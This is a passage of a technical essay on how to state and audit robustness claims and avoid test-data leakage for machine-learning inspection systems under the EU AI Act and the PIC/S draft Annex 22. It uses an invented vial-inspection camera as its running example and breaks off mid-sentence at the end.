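The AI Act does not define robustness. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds unexpected situations and suggests mechanisms that let a system interrupt its operation safely. A vial line that stops when its lamp fails would therefore count in its maker's favour under the Act. Under a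 literal reading of TÜV AUSTRIA's definition, however, the camera has not retained its performance, because it has stopped inspecting. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds that the Act also leaves unclear how accuracy relates to robustness and what "consistent" performance means.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which Europe has adopted, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No camera can meet that description, because none works with its lens covered. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An organisation has to say which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. Schweighofer and colleagues, drawing on two other ISO/IEC documents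 (TS 25058 and 25059), define robustness more narrowly as maintaining performance under changing environmental conditions without retraining the system or changing its initial configuration. The last condition is useful to an auditor because it stops a supplier from retuning the camera before each test and then presenting the results as evidence about one unchanging product.

The draft Annex 22 does not use the word "robustness". PIC/S asks for a test showing that the model is "generalising well", which it explains as satisfactory performance with new data from the intended use. That clause alone would allow a plant to test its camera only under new lamps. Other clauses mostly prevent this, because the intended use must cover "all common and rare variations" of the input and the test data must reflect them.

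TÜV AUSTRIA's definition is the most useful of these for an audit, because once the organisation has named the level and the deviations, a test can show that the claim is false.

### Accuracy, generalisation, reliability and security

Accuracy is how often a model is right under the test conditions. Suppose the vial camera catches 98% of defective vials under new lamps and 70% under old ones. It performs well under expected conditions but is not robust to ageing lamps. A second camera that catches 80% under both is robust to ageing lamps but does not meet the needs of a plant that must catch 95%.

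Generalisation means performing well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that robustness requires generalisation and also good performance in conditions that differ from those of training. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a model that has learned to predict "cow" from grass. An ordinary test set of cows in meadows would miss the flaw, but the model would fail on a cow on a beach.

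Reliability means working without failure for a stated time. A camera with a loose cable is unreliable however good its model is. A camera may also run for three years without trouble because its lamps never aged, but that record shows little about how it would perform with aged lamps.

Security concerns deliberate interference. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as placing unintentional causes under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from a workshop of German security and testing bodies, makes the same distinction. Schweighofer and colleagues, however, treat manipulated inputs as one aspect of robustness. Either arrangement can work, but the safety case should specify who tests for manipulation. Otherwise the safety and security teams may each assume the other has done it.

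### The template claim

A testable robustness claim has five slots:

> For inputs from domain D, under deviations S, metric M stays at or above threshold T, with confidence C.

In symbols, M(f, Dₛ) ≥ T for every deviation s in S, where f is the model and Dₛ is the domain after that deviation. For the invented vial camera, one such claim might be: "For vials from line 2, at any lamp brightness from 70% to 100% of its value when new, the camera rejects at least 95% of cracked vials, with 95% confidence." A second claim would set the minimum share of good vials the camera must accept, because a camera that rejects every vial would satisfy the first.

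The template closely follows Freiesleben and Grote. They describe robustness as a relation between a target that should stay stable (here M) and a modifier that changes (the lamp), over a limited range of changes (S) and up to a tolerance (T). They call S the "domain", which is easy to confuse with the operating domain D.

**D, the operating domain,** takes the most work to write down and has its own heading below.

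**S, the deviations,** needs physical limits, such as "70% to 100% brightness" instead of "poor lighting". Freiesleben and Grote note that robustness is trivial if the modifier has no effect on the target. For example, a plant could pass 30 tests of deviations that never affect the image, such as the temperature in another room. S should contain changes that might plausibly alter the model's output, and the claim should specify whether they can occur together. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One subjected a kidney cancer classifier to six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared the same performance score before and after the change, but their deviations were so different that a result about attacks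 doesn't support a claim about X-rays from another country, or vice versa.

**M, the metric,** should reflect the harm. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should keep out harmful films even if it blocks some good ones, with a shoplifting detector whose users may accept false alarms. Performance scores also hide some instability. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises the common practice of measuring robustness through task scores such as accuracy, as if it were ordinary generalisation, and finds no theoretical justification for it. A vial camera might catch 190 of 200 defective vials under each of two lamps but miss a different ten each time. The score would be identical, but 20 decisions would have changed. The plant can detect this by photographing the same vials under both lamps and counting the changed decisions. Missed defects harm patients,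 so the score should stay in the claim, with the count of changed decisions beside it as a warning that many vials lie close to the decision boundary.

**T, the threshold,** can be an absolute level or a maximum drop. The statistical methods in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 define robustness as a limited drop from performance on undisturbed data. A drop is easy to compare between models but favours bad ones, because a camera that starts at 60% has less room to fall than one that starts higher. An absolute level is safer for an acceptance criterion. The threshold should apply to each deviation separately. If the vial camera catches 98%, 97%, 96% and 91% of cracks at four brightness levels, the average of 95.5% can meet a threshold that the 91% at the dimmest level does not.

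**C, the confidence,** accounts only for chance in the selection of test examples. At 95% confidence, a model whose true performance is below T would pass the test at most 5% of the time. C doesn't measure how well D describes the real line, so a reviewer should not read C as the probability that the camera is safe.

### Writing down the operating domain

TÜV AUSTRIA requires a Stochastic Application Domain Definition. "Stochastic" means that it covers how often inputs occur as well as which ones are allowed. Schweighofer and colleagues divide it into three parts, illustrated here with the invented vial line:

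1. The data-generating process and operating context, meaning how inputs arise in practice. Vials of three products leave the filling machine, pass a lamp and stop in front of the camera.
2. The technical requirements for inputs. The photograph has a stated resolution and exposure, and the glass is clear and comes from one of two named suppliers.
3. The sampling strategy, a procedure that someone with access to the whole domain could follow to draw independent test examples. Staff take vials at random times from every shift over three months, and collect extra defective ones by a stated method.

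The first two parts let an informed person decide whether the model applies to a given vial. The third specifies the distribution p(x) behind any reported score, so that an outsider can interpret the score and repeat the test.

Schweighofer and colleagues explain the need for the third part with a model that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The factory makes 80% of its parts in blue and 20% in red, and the model scores 80% accuracy. If the testers drew parts at random from production, the model may have judged every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they drew equal numbers of each colour, that same model would score only 50%. To reach 80% on the equal sample, a model that is perfect on blue parts must get at least 60% of the red ones right:

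0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

On ordinary production this second model would score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%. The figure "80% accurate" therefore fits two very different models, and a reader needs to know the sampling plan to tell them apart. The better plan depends on the purpose of the test. The random sample predicts the overall error rate in production, while the equal sample exposes weakness on red parts but gives them more weight than they have in production.

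In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S calls the domain the input sample space and asks for a detailed description of the expected data, including limitations and possible erroneous or biased inputs. The manufacturer should divide this space into subgroups where applicable. PIC/S suggests grouping by decision ("accept" or "reject"), by site or equipment, by material or product, and by the type and severity of defects. A process expert must take responsibility for the description, and the manufacturer must approve it before acceptance testing starts. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose model fails on tinted glass could remove tinted glass from the domain and claim that the model passed.

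The draft does not explicitly require a plant to state how often each variation occurs, so a plant could satisfy it and still be unable to calculate an expected error rate. TÜV AUSTRIA's sampling strategy supplies that information. It makes sense for the vial plant to write one document that satisfies the draft and includes these frequencies.

Even with a careful description of the domain, two people may disagree about whether a faintly green vial is "clear". Schweighofer and colleagues borrow the legal idea of the "average informed user" and treat the domain as what reasonably informed readers would collectively understand the description to mean. An auditor can easily test for disagreement by showing three people from the plant several borderline vials and asking which ones the description covers. The TÜV AUSTRIA auditors have also found more obvious faults. One definition ignored the recording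 equipment, and some systems were intended for all of Europe although their makers had collected data only in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

Whoever writes the claim must also decide which conditions belong in D and which in S. An ageing lamp is a deviation under TÜV AUSTRIA's definition if the domain assumes new lamps, but under Annex 22 it may be one of the "rare variations" inside the sample space. The choice can change the test result. Suppose a dim lamp affects 1% of vials and cuts the camera's sensitivity from 97% to 40%. If those vials are included in D at that frequency, overall sensitivity falls only to about 96.4% and the camera still passes, but it fails if they are tested separately as part of S. Conditions that could cause serious harm while they last should therefore have their own test, even if they are rare.

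### Three hard cases

The first is a model that abstains on everything unfamiliar and passes those cases to a person. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that performed as well as certified eye doctors during development. In a field study in Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. Abstaining was safer than guessing, but the clinics did not get the service they could have expected from the test results.

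Whether such a model meets the claim depends on how M counts abstentions. Suppose that under an old lamp the invented vial camera rejects 150 of the day's 200 defective vials, accepts 4 and sends 46 to human inspectors. It caught 150 of the 154 defective vials it decided on, or 97%. If every abstention counts as a miss, it caught 75%. If the inspectors catch 95% of the vials they receive, the whole line catches about 194 of 200, or 97%, although the inspectors may do worse on vials that are hard to judge. All three figures are correct, so the claim must specify which one it uses. It must also limit abstentions. If the camera also sends 20% of good vials to the inspectors, they must check about 20,000 more vials a day. PIC/S asks manufacturers to consider an "undecided" output when the model's confidence is very low, but sets no limit on how often a model may use it.

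In the second case, a model comes with a proof that tiny changes to any pixel cannot alter its decision on the test photographs, but it fails under a new lamp. It is robust when S is the set of tiny pixel changes, but not when S is the change in lighting. A new lamp changes thousands of pixels together and by large amounts, so the proof does not cover it. The plant may include the proof in its safety case, but not as support for a claim about lighting.

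The third is a model that performs well on average but badly on one subgroup, such as the one that misjudged every red part. Red parts are inside the domain, so this is strictly a failure of accuracy. It becomes a failure of robustness when the mix of parts changes. If customers order more red parts and their share rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, even though the model and the parts themselves are the same. The incident-rating tool that Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online failed in a similar way when the drug company used it at a packaging site.

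The remedy is to make a separate claim for each subgroup. An overall score is a weighted average of the subgroup scores, so if every subgroup reaches 95%, any mixture of them does too. Schweighofer and colleagues regard a change in the mix as harmless when each subgroup still meets its minimum requirement. Subgroup claims protect only against changes in proportion, however, and the number of subgroups grows quickly. Three defect types, four glass suppliers and five products make 60 combinations, so a collection of 300 vials averages only five per combination. The plant therefore has to choose subgroups by where a physical difference could plausibly confuse the camera and where a miss would do most harm.

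### Deliberately manipulated inputs

An ageing lamp changes an image without regard to the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for them. Schweighofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the input x, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and ε limits the size of the change so that people are unlikely to notice it. A test with random noise samples typical values of δ, but an attacker chooses the worst one, so good results with noise are only weak evidence that the model can withstand manipulation.

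TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors require the organisation to assess how someone could attack the system, which generally includes defining a measure of how large a manipulation is. The organisation must also assess possible defences and their feasibility, then test the model with current attack methods suited to its type of data and measure separately how much any defence adds. An auditor should also ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, because Schweighofer and colleagues report that defences are still weak against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. They also report that manipulated inputs made for one model often work against another trained on the same data, so keeping the model secret gives limited protection.

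Article 15 also covers interference before deployment, such as tampering with training data or pre-trained components, so auditors can ask where both came from and who could change them. The draft Annex 22 has no clause on manipulated inputs, although it requires measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. On the vial line, an attacker would need access to the camera, the lamp or the connection between camera and computer. Records of who has that access may be more useful than an elaborate attack test, which matters much more for a system that receives images from strangers over the internet.

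### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model behaves in a specified way for every input in a defined set. Testing inputs one at a time cannot cover such a set, because even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 241 digits.

A toy model shows how a robustness proof works. It takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b, each from 0 to 1, and rejects the vial if the score s = 3a − 2b + 0.1 is above zero. For a cracked vial with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.3, so the model rejects it. If each pixel may change by up to 0.03, close to the limit of 8/255 that researchers often use for images, the score can fall by at most 3 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.15. It therefore stays at or above 0.15, which proves that the model still rejects the vial for every allowed combination of changes.

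Now a new lamp puts a reflection on the second pixel and raises b to 0.7. The score drops to −0.1 and the model accepts the cracked vial. The proof was correct, but this change was outside the set it covered. Engineers can extend the set if they can describe the lamp's effect on the pixels in a formula. For example, if dimming multiplies both pixels by the same factor k between 0.7 and 1, the score is 0.2k + 0.1, which never falls below 0.24. This second proof covers only uniform dimming, and a real lamp may dim more on one side or change colour.

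A common method for neural networks is to calculate the range of possible values after each layer from the range before it. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and in a large network they can become so wide that the tool cannot prove the model is stable even when it is. Exact methods avoid this but can take too long.

Tamponi and colleagues note that formal methods in general rely on restrictive assumptions. Three limits matter most to an auditor:

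- A proof of stability does not show that the original answer was right. If the model accepts a cracked vial, a proof may show that it will go on accepting it.
- A proof of this kind usually covers the surroundings of one photograph. Engineers can repeat it for each test photograph and report the share for which it succeeds, but extending that share to future vials again requires a representative sample.
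- The proof concerns the model as a mathematical function. It does not cover the lens, the conveyor or rounding errors on the installed computer unless the engineers include them.

Formal proof is strongest where the inputs are few and have clear physical meaning. For a small model that reads four temperatures and sets a valve, engineers may be able to prove a property such as "the valve never opens above 90 °C" over the whole permitted input range. That property is also the safety requirement.

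### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input in a defined set | Whether the set matches real conditions |
| Statistical test | Performance under each tested deviation, with a known margin of error | Deviations that nobody tested, and whether the sample fits the domain |
| Field records | Performance in conditions that have occurred | Conditions that have not occurred, and errors that nobody noticed |
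| Process evidence | People followed a sound procedure and the records are genuine | Whether the model works |

Statistical tests should provide most of the evidence for a model such as the vial camera, because they measure M directly on real inputs. Their weakness is that they cover only the deviations someone chose to test. Besides statistical and formal methods, the ISO/IEC report describes a third family, empirical methods, which covers experiments, observation and expert judgement. These are useful mainly for deciding what to test. For example, a maintenance technician may know that condensation forms on the camera window on humid mornings, which no statistical method would have suggested.

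An auditor should check two things before relying on field records. The first is how the plant determined whether each vial was defective, because a cracked vial that the camera accepted may never lead to a complaint. The second is which deviations occurred during the period the records cover. If lamp brightness never fell below 85%, two years of good results do not support a claim of robustness down to 70%.

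Process evidence is the easiest to collect and audit, so it tends to make up most of the file. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness test reports. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks on whether the system has undergone stress testing and whether mechanisms for detecting drift are in place, as well as a check on deliberately injected faults. As with the notified bodies' questionnaire, a "yes" is not enough, because a plant could truthfully give it after a stress test that the camera failed. The auditor has to compare the result with T.

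Berghoff and colleagues saw the same imbalance in 2022, when they rated how well auditors could examine different aspects of AI. Traceability and risk management scored highest because established audit methods apply to them. Robustness was among the aspects that needed the most work. The scores were based on experience and intuition, and the team warned readers not to overrate them.

Process evidence is still necessary, because only records of data access can rule out leakage of the test photographs into training.

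### Demonstrated or merely asserted

Robustness counts as demonstrated when the organisation filled in all five slots before testing, the results meet T for every deviation in S, and a model that lacked the property would probably have failed the same test. Someone outside the team must be able to repeat the test from the written description. The organisation also needs separate evidence that the tested deviations resemble the real ones. For example, if it tests with photographs darkened by software, it needs to compare them with photographs taken under aged lamps.

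Robustness is only asserted when a slot is empty or the evidence supports a different claim. "The model achieves 99% accuracy" does not specify S. "We trained the model on images with varied lighting" describes a method that often improves robustness, but the plant still has to measure whether it did. "The supplier has certified the camera" may be good evidence for the supplier's domain, but the plant must still show that its own line falls within that domain.

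A failed test can still lead to a demonstrated claim. If the invented vial camera meets its threshold down to 80% brightness but not at 70%, the plant can narrow S to the range from 80% to 100% and install a light meter that stops the line below 80%. The plant then has to test both the narrower claim, on fresh vials, and the meter, because the safety of the line now depends on both.

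## Questions about preprocessing and data handling

A test result supports a robustness claim only if the test photographs reach the model in the same form as photographs from the production line and were not used to develop the model. The first condition depends on preprocessing, which covers every step between the raw data and the model, such as cleaning, scaling, cropping and filling gaps. The second can fail through leakage, which inflates test results by giving the model information during development that it will not have in use.

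In the invented vial example, the camera photographs each vial ten times while the vial rotates. Software crops out the background, shrinks each picture from 2,000 to 500 pixels across and adjusts the brightness. The model then makes one decision per vial.

### The notified bodies' questions

Team-NB and IG-NB ask eight questions about preprocessing without explaining what each is for. Each question corresponds to a recognisable failure. The table combines the first two questions and takes its example failures from the invented vial line.

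| Question | Failure it can expose | What a reviewer can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Does a written procedure describe every processing step? | An engineer brightened dark training photographs by hand, and nobody built that step into the line | The code, and the same output from a run by someone outside the team |
| How does the manufacturer check intermediate and final results, and does the risk determine how closely? | The crop cuts off the stopper of the tallest vials | Pictures saved after each step, for every product |
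| How does the procedure handle different scales and units? | One camera records exposure in milliseconds, another in microseconds | Checks that stop processing when a value is impossible |
| How does it handle different measurement methods? | One site finds cracks by eye and another with a leak test, so "cracked" means two things | Both methods applied to the same vials |
| How does it handle values that share a name? | "Result" is the inspector's first decision in one file and the decision after rechecking in another | A written definition of every column |
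| How does it handle missing values, outliers and unusable data, and why? | The software replaces a lost photograph with a black one | Counts of what each rule changed or removed |
| How does the manufacturer control changes to preprocessing? | An update to an image library alters how pictures shrink | Version records, and outputs from before and after the update |

The questions about units and shared names matter most for models that read tables of sensor values from several sites. For a model that uses a single camera, an auditor can cover them quickly and spend more time on intermediate checks and missing data. Outliers need particular care in inspection work, because an unusual-looking vial may have the defect that the model has to find.

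In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks manufacturers to specify any preprocessing of test data in advance and to explain why it represents the conditions of use. If the preprocessing weren't specified in advance, an engineer could try five brightness corrections on the test photographs and report the best score. The explanation is equally important, because a correction specified in advance still doesn't belong in the test if the production line's computer is too slow to perform it.

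### How leakage happens

The simplest kind of leakage comes from duplicates. If the same photograph is in both the training and the test set, the model can score well on it by memorizing it. An auditor can find exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A resized copy has a different fingerprint, so the auditor should also compare the images themselves.

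Oversampling creates duplicates on purpose. Cracked vials are rare, so engineers may copy photographs of them to give the model more examples. Suppose the vial plant turns 100 photographs of cracks into 1,000 by including each one ten times, and then sends a random 20% to the test set. A photograph in the test set will almost certainly have a copy in the training set, because the chance that its nine other copies all went to the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The engineers can avoid this by splitting the data first and copying photographs only within the training set.

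Target leakage occurs when an input reveals the answer. One medical study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Data collection can also introduce leakage. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that identifies birds by their calls, with recordings of different species from sources that compress audio differently. The model can learn to recognise the compression instead of the calls. The vial plant would have the same problem if its laboratory photographed the defective vials and the line camera photographed the good ones. Training a small model on each input alone can reveal such clues. If file size alone predicts cracks, the data contain a clue that will not exist on the line.

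Temporal leakage gives a model information from the future. For example, if a model predicts pump failures from hourly readings, a random split may put the 10 o'clock reading in the test set and the 9 and 11 o'clock readings in the training set, although in use the model will never have the later reading. Training on older data and testing on the most recent prevents this. The same split also suits the vial camera, because its lamp ages. A random split would let the model train on photographs from every stage of ageing, but in production the lamp is usually older than it was in any training photograph.

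Selecting inputs on the whole dataset can make worthless ones look useful. Suppose an engineer has 40 vials and 1,000 measurements of each, and every measurement agrees with the right answer half the time, purely by chance. About eight of the 1,000 will happen to agree with it for at least 28 of the 40 vials. If the engineer picks those eight measurements and then splits the vials into training and test sets, the measurements will agree with the right answer for about 70% of the test vials, but for only half of any new vials.

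Scaling can leak information in the same way. Engineers often subtract the average brightness from each photograph, and if they calculate that average from all the photographs, the test set influences training, although the effect is usually small with thousands of photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues advise computing these transformations separately for the training and test sets. Taken literally, this advice causes a different error. Suppose the training photographs have an average brightness of 100 and the test photographs, taken under an old lamp, average 80. Subtracting 80 from the test photographs removes the dimness, so the model appears robust to old lamps. On the production line, the software subtracts the stored value of 100, and the dimness remains. The engineers should therefore calculate the average from the training set and apply it unchanged in testing and production.

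### Splitting by patient, vial or batch

Group leakage occurs when related examples fall on both sides of the split. The best-known case is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which trained a pneumonia-detection model on 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. In the first version, the researchers split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, so many patients had X-rays in both sets. A model can then score well partly by matching a patient's anatomy to a diagnosis in the training set. In a later version, the researchers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set.

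Schweighofer and colleagues report that performance was poorer after the correction. For pneumonia, however, the score rose from 0.763 to 0.768, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. The researchers had also changed the sizes of the sets, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of the leak. A reviewer should still reject the first figure, because nobody could have known from it how the model would do on new patients. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) points out that Guan and colleagues reported better results on the same images but again split them without keeping each patient's images in one set.

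The vial camera takes ten photographs of each vial, which creates the same risk. Suppose the invented plant collects 200 vials from each of 25 batches, including extra defective ones, for a total of 5,000 vials and 50,000 photographs. If the engineers put a random 20% of the photographs in the test set, almost every test photograph will show a vial that also appears in the training set from another angle. A scratch on the glass or the shape of a crack is enough to identify the vial.

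Splitting by vial removes that problem, but vials from one batch still share their glass, filling machine settings and lamp age. If one worn part caused all the cracks in a batch, those cracks will look alike. To learn how the camera will perform on future batches, the plant should assign whole batches to each set, for example 16 to training, four to validation and the five most recent to the test. The sensitivities in this table are invented.

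| Unit of the split | What test and training photographs share | Claim that the result supports | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The vial itself | The model recognises defects on vials it has seen | 99% |
| Vial | Batch, glass, lamp and often the cause of the defect | The model works on new vials from the same batches | 97% |
| Batch | The line and its general procedures | The model works on new batches from this line | 93% |

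Only the last figure is relevant to the plant's claim, and it is below the 95% criterion. The drawback of splitting by batch is that five batches may not contain every product and defect type. The engineers have to check this before training starts and collect more batches if any are missing. To claim that the camera also works on a second line, the plant would need test vials from that line.

### How common leakage is

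Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, raised the total in May 2024 to 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. The proportion of papers in which reviewers found problems varies widely: 156 of 171 in law, 22 of 30 in computer security and 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging.

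Kapoor and Narayanan included only reviews that had found errors, so their count does not show what share of all research is affected. They also define "leakage" broadly enough to cover test sets that do not represent the population of interest. However, most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total is a vast underestimate.

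Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war prediction is more useful to an auditor than the total. Several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in every one, none of it visible from reading the papers. In one paper, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

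A reviewer who reads only the test report of a vial camera is in the same position. The reviewer should at least request a list of the vial and batch numbers in each set, along with the code that made the split. Comparing the lists takes minutes, and no batch should appear in more than one set. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose a 21-question "model info sheet" in which researchers argue that each type of leakage is absent. They note that people who cannot reproduce the analysis cannot verify the answers.

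Unlike many scientists, product makers can try the model on a small scale in real use. The vial plant could let the camera judge vials for a month while the inspectors still make every decision. Vials filled that month cannot have been in the training set, so a sharp fall from the test score would suggest leakage or a mismatch between test and production. A smaller fall might go unnoticed, because in a month the plant would find few defects that both the inspectors and the camera had missed.

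### Who has had access to the test data

PIC/S allows two ways of keeping test data independent. The manufacturer can collect the data after finishing training and validation, or split them from a larger pool before training starts. Collecting them afterwards gives stronger evidence because the test data did not exist during training. This may be impractical when defects are rare and the plant needs months to collect enough examples.

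PIC/S adds several controls, each aimed at a different failure. All except the rule on access apply whichever way the manufacturer obtained the test data:

- **Access.** If the manufacturer splits a pool, the people who develop and train the model must never have had access to the test data, and a log must record who opens or changes them. Otherwise a developer could look at the missed cracks and add similar ones to the training set.
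- **Use.** The manufacturer records which data it used for testing, when and how many times. An unrecorded first run could hide a failure that the engineers then corrected for. Repeated testing also makes the final score less reliable, for statistical reasons that belong with the question of how much test evidence is enough.
- **Physical objects.** Objects in the final test must not have served in training or validation, "unless features are independent". This covers a cracked vial that someone photographs again months later. New photographs of an old crack are not independent, so the vial plant needs to number its defective vials permanently.
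- **Staff.** Someone who has seen the test data should not help to train the same model. Where a small organisation cannot avoid this, that person may work on training only together with a colleague who has not seen them.

Working in pairs is the weakest of these controls because a colleague can see what someone types but not what that person remembers about the test vials. A small plant would have a better answer if another site kept the test vials and ran the test.

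An access log can also be incomplete. If it starts in March but the engineers took the photographs in January, it cannot show who copied them in February. The auditor should compare the log's first entry with the date of the first photograph, and ask where the camera and the laboratory computers store their own copies.

It is harder to show that test data are independent of training data when someone else trained the model. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that a manufacturer cannot readily prove this independence for large language models, because their training data are unknown. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale with a purchased vial-inspection camera, if the supplier photographed the plant's collection of defective vials during a sales trial and later trained on the pictures. The plant can ask the supplier where its training data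 came from. It can also test on vials that it filled after the supplier froze the model, which works even if the supplier will not answer.

### Checking the labels

A test compares the model's answers with labels, so wrong labels can make the model look better or worse than it is. PIC/S asks for a process that ensures the labels are correct to a very high degree, and suggests independent verification by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests.

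Some of these options suit the vial line better than others. Suppose the test set contains 300 defective vials, but inspectors working by eye find only 285 and label the other 15 "good". The camera rejects 279 of the 285 and accepts all 15 that the inspectors missed. Its measured sensitivity is 279 out of 285, or 97.9%, but its true sensitivity is 279 out of 300, or 93%. A second inspector may miss the same 15, because those defects are hard for anyone to see. A leak test would find the cracks among them but not the particles.

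Rajpurkar and colleagues trained their model on labels that a computer program had extracted from written radiology reports. For a test set of 420 X-rays, they asked four radiologists to label every image independently. They then compared the model, and each radiologist in turn, with the majority of three others. This reduces the influence of one person's mistakes, but it still measures agreement among experts, who vary considerably in how they diagnose pneumonia from X-rays.

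Team-NB and IG-NB ask how many people label the data, what training they have and how the manufacturer checks their competence. They also ask whether labellers remain "permanently capable and willing to perform" during the work, which covers fatigue and boredom. Training certificates do not show this, but the vial plant could test it by mixing vials with known defects into each session and recording how many the labellers find in the first hour and in the last.

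PIC/S advises against generating test data or labels, for example with generative AI, and asks anyone who does so for a full justification. A test that uses labels from another model measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes. If a model generates images of cracks for a test, the test covers only the kinds of crack that model can produce. Schweighofer and colleagues found a related problem in their audits. Developers had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions and had never trained or tested their model on real photographs of those conditions.

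### When the line processes images differently

Engineers usually develop a model with flexible research software and then run it on the production computer with faster software. The two programs may follow the same written preprocessing procedure and still produce different images.

Shrinking an image is a good example. Suppose a vertical crack on a vial is one pixel wide, with a brightness of 40 against glass at 200. The development software replaces every four neighbouring pixels in a row with their average, (40 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 160, so the crack remains as a faint line. The production software keeps only every fourth pixel, so the crack disappears three times out of four and otherwise looks much darker than any similar crack in training. Both programs comply with the procedure "resize to 500 pixels".

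Missing values cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a second model on the line uses temperature readings, and one is missing between readings of 10 °C and 14 °C. The development software has the whole file, so it fills the gap with 12 °C. The production software has to fill the gap before the next reading arrives, so it repeats the 10 °C. The model is then tested with better information than it will have once installed.

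Replaying raw production data through both programs reveals such differences:

1. The plant stores the camera's original files for perhaps 1,000 vials from several shifts and all products, including known defective ones.
2. Engineers run those same files through the development software and the production software.
3. They compare the pictures after each step, using a tolerance that they set in advance. The first step at which the pictures differ shows where the fault lies.
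4. They compare the final decisions and examine every vial on which the two programs disagree.

The files should come from production because development files are often too clean and may, for instance, contain no half-empty frames. Replay tests only what happens after the camera has stored the file. If new firmware (the camera's built-in software) sharpens pictures before storing them, both programs receive the sharpened version and their outputs still match. To detect that change, the plant has to photograph the same vials with the old and the new firmware.

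Under the draft Annex 22, a firmware update to a tested system falls under change control, the formal procedure for assessing every change and deciding whether retesting is needed. The manufacturer must fully justify any decision not to retest. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether all data-processing software is under version control, including the libraries it uses. A version list is only useful if it matches the software installed on the production line, so an auditor can pick one library and ask to see its version number on the production computer.

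### Leaving out bad data

Engineers have good reasons to remove some data. A photograph may be a duplicate, or a vial may have broken before the laboratory could confirm its label. Removing data becomes a problem when it excludes cases that will occur when the model is in use.

Suppose a test set contains 300 defective vials, and conveyor vibration blurred the images of 12 of them. The camera system detects 279 of the 288 vials with sharp images and 3 of the 12 with blurred images.

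| Vials counted | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 282 | 94.0% |
| 288, without the blurred ones | 279 | 96.9% |

Dropping the blurred vials lets the camera pass the 95% criterion it would otherwise fail, and makes it look robust to vibration. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an autism prediction study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

PIC/S requires manufacturers to document and fully justify any cleaning or exclusion of test data. Poor image quality does not justify an exclusion if the line also produces poor images. A reviewer can accept an exclusion rule if the plant wrote it before anyone saw the test results and based it on a measurable property of the image, not on whether the model got the answer right. The plant must also apply the rule on the line and have a safe destination for the vials it removes.

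For example, the line's software could measure sharpness and send every blurred vial to a human inspector. If inspectors catch 95% of the defective ones, the camera and inspectors together catch about 97% of the 300. The claim then covers the camera, the sharpness check and the inspectors, so the plant has to test all three. If 4% of all vials are blurred, the inspectors receive 4,000 vials a day, so the plant might prefer to repair the conveyor.

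An auditor can often find undeclared exclusions by adding up the numbers. In the revised pneumonia study, the training, validation and test sets together contain all 30,805 patients but only 105,408 of the 112,120 images. Rajpurkar and colleagues do not explain the other 6,712. The most likely reason is harmless, as these may be further X-rays of the 389 test patients, which the team had to keep out of training. A safety case should state the reason for such exclusions.

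### Weak and strong answers

Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer documents how it ensures that test data have not been used in training and validation. A weak answer from the invented vial plant would be:

> We randomly divided 50,000 photographs into separate sets. No test photograph was used in training.

Both sentences may be true, yet nearly every test vial was in the training set. A strong answer gives the unit of the split and the means of checking it:

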